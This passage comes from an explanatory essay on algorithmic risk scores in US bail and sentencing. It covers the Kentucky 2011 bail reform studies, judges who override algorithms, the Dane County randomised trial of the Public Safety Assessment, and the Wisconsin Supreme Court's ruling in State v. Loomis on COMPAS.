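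### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges release people with low or moderate scores without money bail. Because the scores had existed for decades, the change made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

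One of Albright's (2023) two comparisons was between people with low or moderate scores, who got the new recommendation, and people with high scores, who didn't. For example, if bail without money became 20 percentage points more common in the first group and 5 points more common in the second, Albright would attribute the 15-point difference to the recommendation. This assumes that, without the recommendation, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

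Albright's other comparison was of people on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, much as in Cowgill's study. The label changes at that cut-off as well as the recommendation, so Albright subtracted any jump that already existed there before June 2011.

The 2023 version of the study put the increase in bail without money at about 50 percent, and a later version by Albright puts it at 30 to 40 percent for cases near the cut-off. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points.

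Albright thinks the recommendation influenced judges because they could expect less blame if someone they released on the state's recommendation then committed a crime. But Albright found that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, which widened the racial gap among people with identical scores.

An earlier study of the 2011 reform by Megan Stevenson, who also co-wrote the Virginia study, found much less change. Cowgill and Tucker report that judges overruled the guidance in most cases, release became only slightly more common, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose a little. These effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson concluded that the results should "ease (but not eliminate)" the worry that scores widen racial disparities.

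Albright measured whether judges set money bail for the people the recommendation covered, while Stevenson measured how many defendants got out of jail. A large change in the first need not produce a large change in the second, because a defendant can pay a small bond and go home, or avoid money bail and stay in jail for another reason. In a brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

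*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compares people booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted a risk score. With the score, judges released more people without money bail and detained fewer, and poor defendants seem to have benefited most. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly.

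### Judges who overrule the algorithm

A judge who overrules a recommendation may have information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this on bail decisions that judges in one American city made from October 2016 onwards. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the setting. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could deal with the selective labels problem much as the New York studies had.

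"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges would have done as well by picking at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The study covered 62 judges, so the better tenth is about six people, too few to support firm conclusions about what they had in common. Still, the researchers found suggestive differences when they added details from the case files. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will get into trouble before trial.

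The effect of overrides on racial gaps depends on which judges make them. A county that forbade overrides would improve most of its judges' decisions but lose the benefit of what the best ones know. Some of the judges who did worse may have been pursuing other goals, like those in Virginia.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

All the evidence so far comes from non-randomised comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with a risk tool, but the reviewers rated more than half of those studies at serious risk of bias. A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. The first one in a real court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers from Harvard Law School's A2J Lab and elsewhere tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

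The PSA, an alternative to COMPAS, uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Another formula combines the scores with the county's tolerance for risk and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. The judge received the PSA in a random half of cases, while in the other half the researchers calculated the recommendation but the judge didn't see it.

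Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. These totals come from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Judge set cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |

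When the judge could see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), agreement with its recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 10. But the use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent, and the judge followed visible PSA recommendations for cash bail only 52 percent of the time.

To test whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe false positives directly, which is the selective labels problem again, but randomisation makes it possible to work around this.

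Suppose each half of the trial has 100 cases, and the judge gives 75 people in each half signature bonds. Without the score, 60 of them behave and 15 don't. With it, 63 behave and 12 don't. Because the cases were divided at random, about the same number of people in each half, N, would behave if everyone had a signature bond. The false positives are then N − 60 without the score and N − 63 with it. Whatever N is, the score has removed three false positives as well as three false negatives.

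In the real data, the PSA produced no statistically significant change in either kind of error or their total. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and separately for white, non-white, male and female defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in 2025.

The researchers call their estimates "relatively precise", but the intervals include effects large enough to matter to a county. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of 5 to 7 percentage points either way for the change in the total error rate, depending on the outcome. The trial could therefore easily have missed it if the PSA had prevented 5 wrong decisions in every 100 cases. This calculation assumes that people on signature bonds misbehaved about as often as everyone in the file. Adjusting for the details of each case, as the researchers did, should narrow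 the margin somewhat.

The margin is much wider for comparisons by race. For new crimes, the same calculation gives about 14 points either way for the difference between the PSA's effects on white and non-white defendants. The trial therefore rules out only a drastic change in racial fairness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendations automatically. They could calculate only upper and lower limits, because the PSA would have released some people whom the judge never released on a signature bond. These limits still showed that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, especially by demanding cash bail from people who would have behaved. For violent crime, the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher. A large language model tried in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

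The apparently opposite result in New York, where an algorithm beat the judges, came from a different kind of comparison, which held the number of people in jail constant. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases and the judge set it in 25 percent, while only 5 percent of defendants were accused of a new violent crime. Recommending cash bail that often was bound to produce a poor result on violence when false positives and false negatives were counted as equally bad. The county could have raised the threshold for cash bail without changing the scores, so the result counts against the recommendations more than against the PSA's ability to rank people by risk.

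### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, filed on 13 July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had already decided how far the state's judges could use such scores. COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk. He argued that the score's role in his sentence violated his right to due process because the formula was a trade secret, which kept him from challenging its scientific validity, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected his appeal.

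The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing if it is "used properly, observing the limitations and cautions" in the opinion. The report a judge receives before sentencing must carry written warnings about the secrecy of the formula, the state of its validation and the concern that it may disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. The ruling came less than two months after *Machine Bias* and cited it, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported.

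Equivant, the maker of COMPAS, presented *State v. Eric L. Loomis* as a victory. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company stressed that the score had not determined the outcome, since the sentencing judge had named other factors that supported it. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely on" it, and complained that the majority had used the two terms interchangeably.

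That distinction seems hard to enforce, because a judge who would have given the same sentence anyway and a judge whom the score persuaded can write the same explanation. Judges also learn from the warnings that some scores are wrong, but not which ones, so they have to decide whose scores to distrust. In Kentucky, judges with that kind of discretion followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score.

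### Whether removing the tool would make courts more racist

Human judges were already making the decisions that Stucchio warned against returning to them. Taking COMPAS away from a Broward judge would remove one piece of information from a hearing of two or three minutes. His argument depends on whether the racial gap is larger without that information than with it.

None of these studies found that giving judges a risk score narrowed the racial gap overall. The Broward sentencing study and the Kentucky bail study found that the gap widened, and in Virginia it did not change statewide. These results don't support the prediction that removing scores would make courts more racist. They are not strong evidence that removal would make courts fairer either, because only the Dane County study was a randomised trial and its results on race are too imprecise to help.

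How often defendants are jailed matters to them, as well as the size of the racial gap. If Bahl and colleagues are right, COMPAS reduced confinement for Black defendants, and reduced it more for white defendants. Removing the tool might then narrow the gap but send more Black people to jail. Stucchio could reasonably argue against removal on those grounds, but that argument would be about how many people a county jails, not about racism.

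His argument is stronger for a court that must follow an algorithm, because its judges could not override it selectively. The New York simulation suggests that such a rule could reduce both jailing and racial disparity if it were designed to do so. COMPAS would have been a poor choice for such a rule in Broward County, because detaining everyone with a higher-risk label would have produced the same 24-point racial gap in detention as in the labels.
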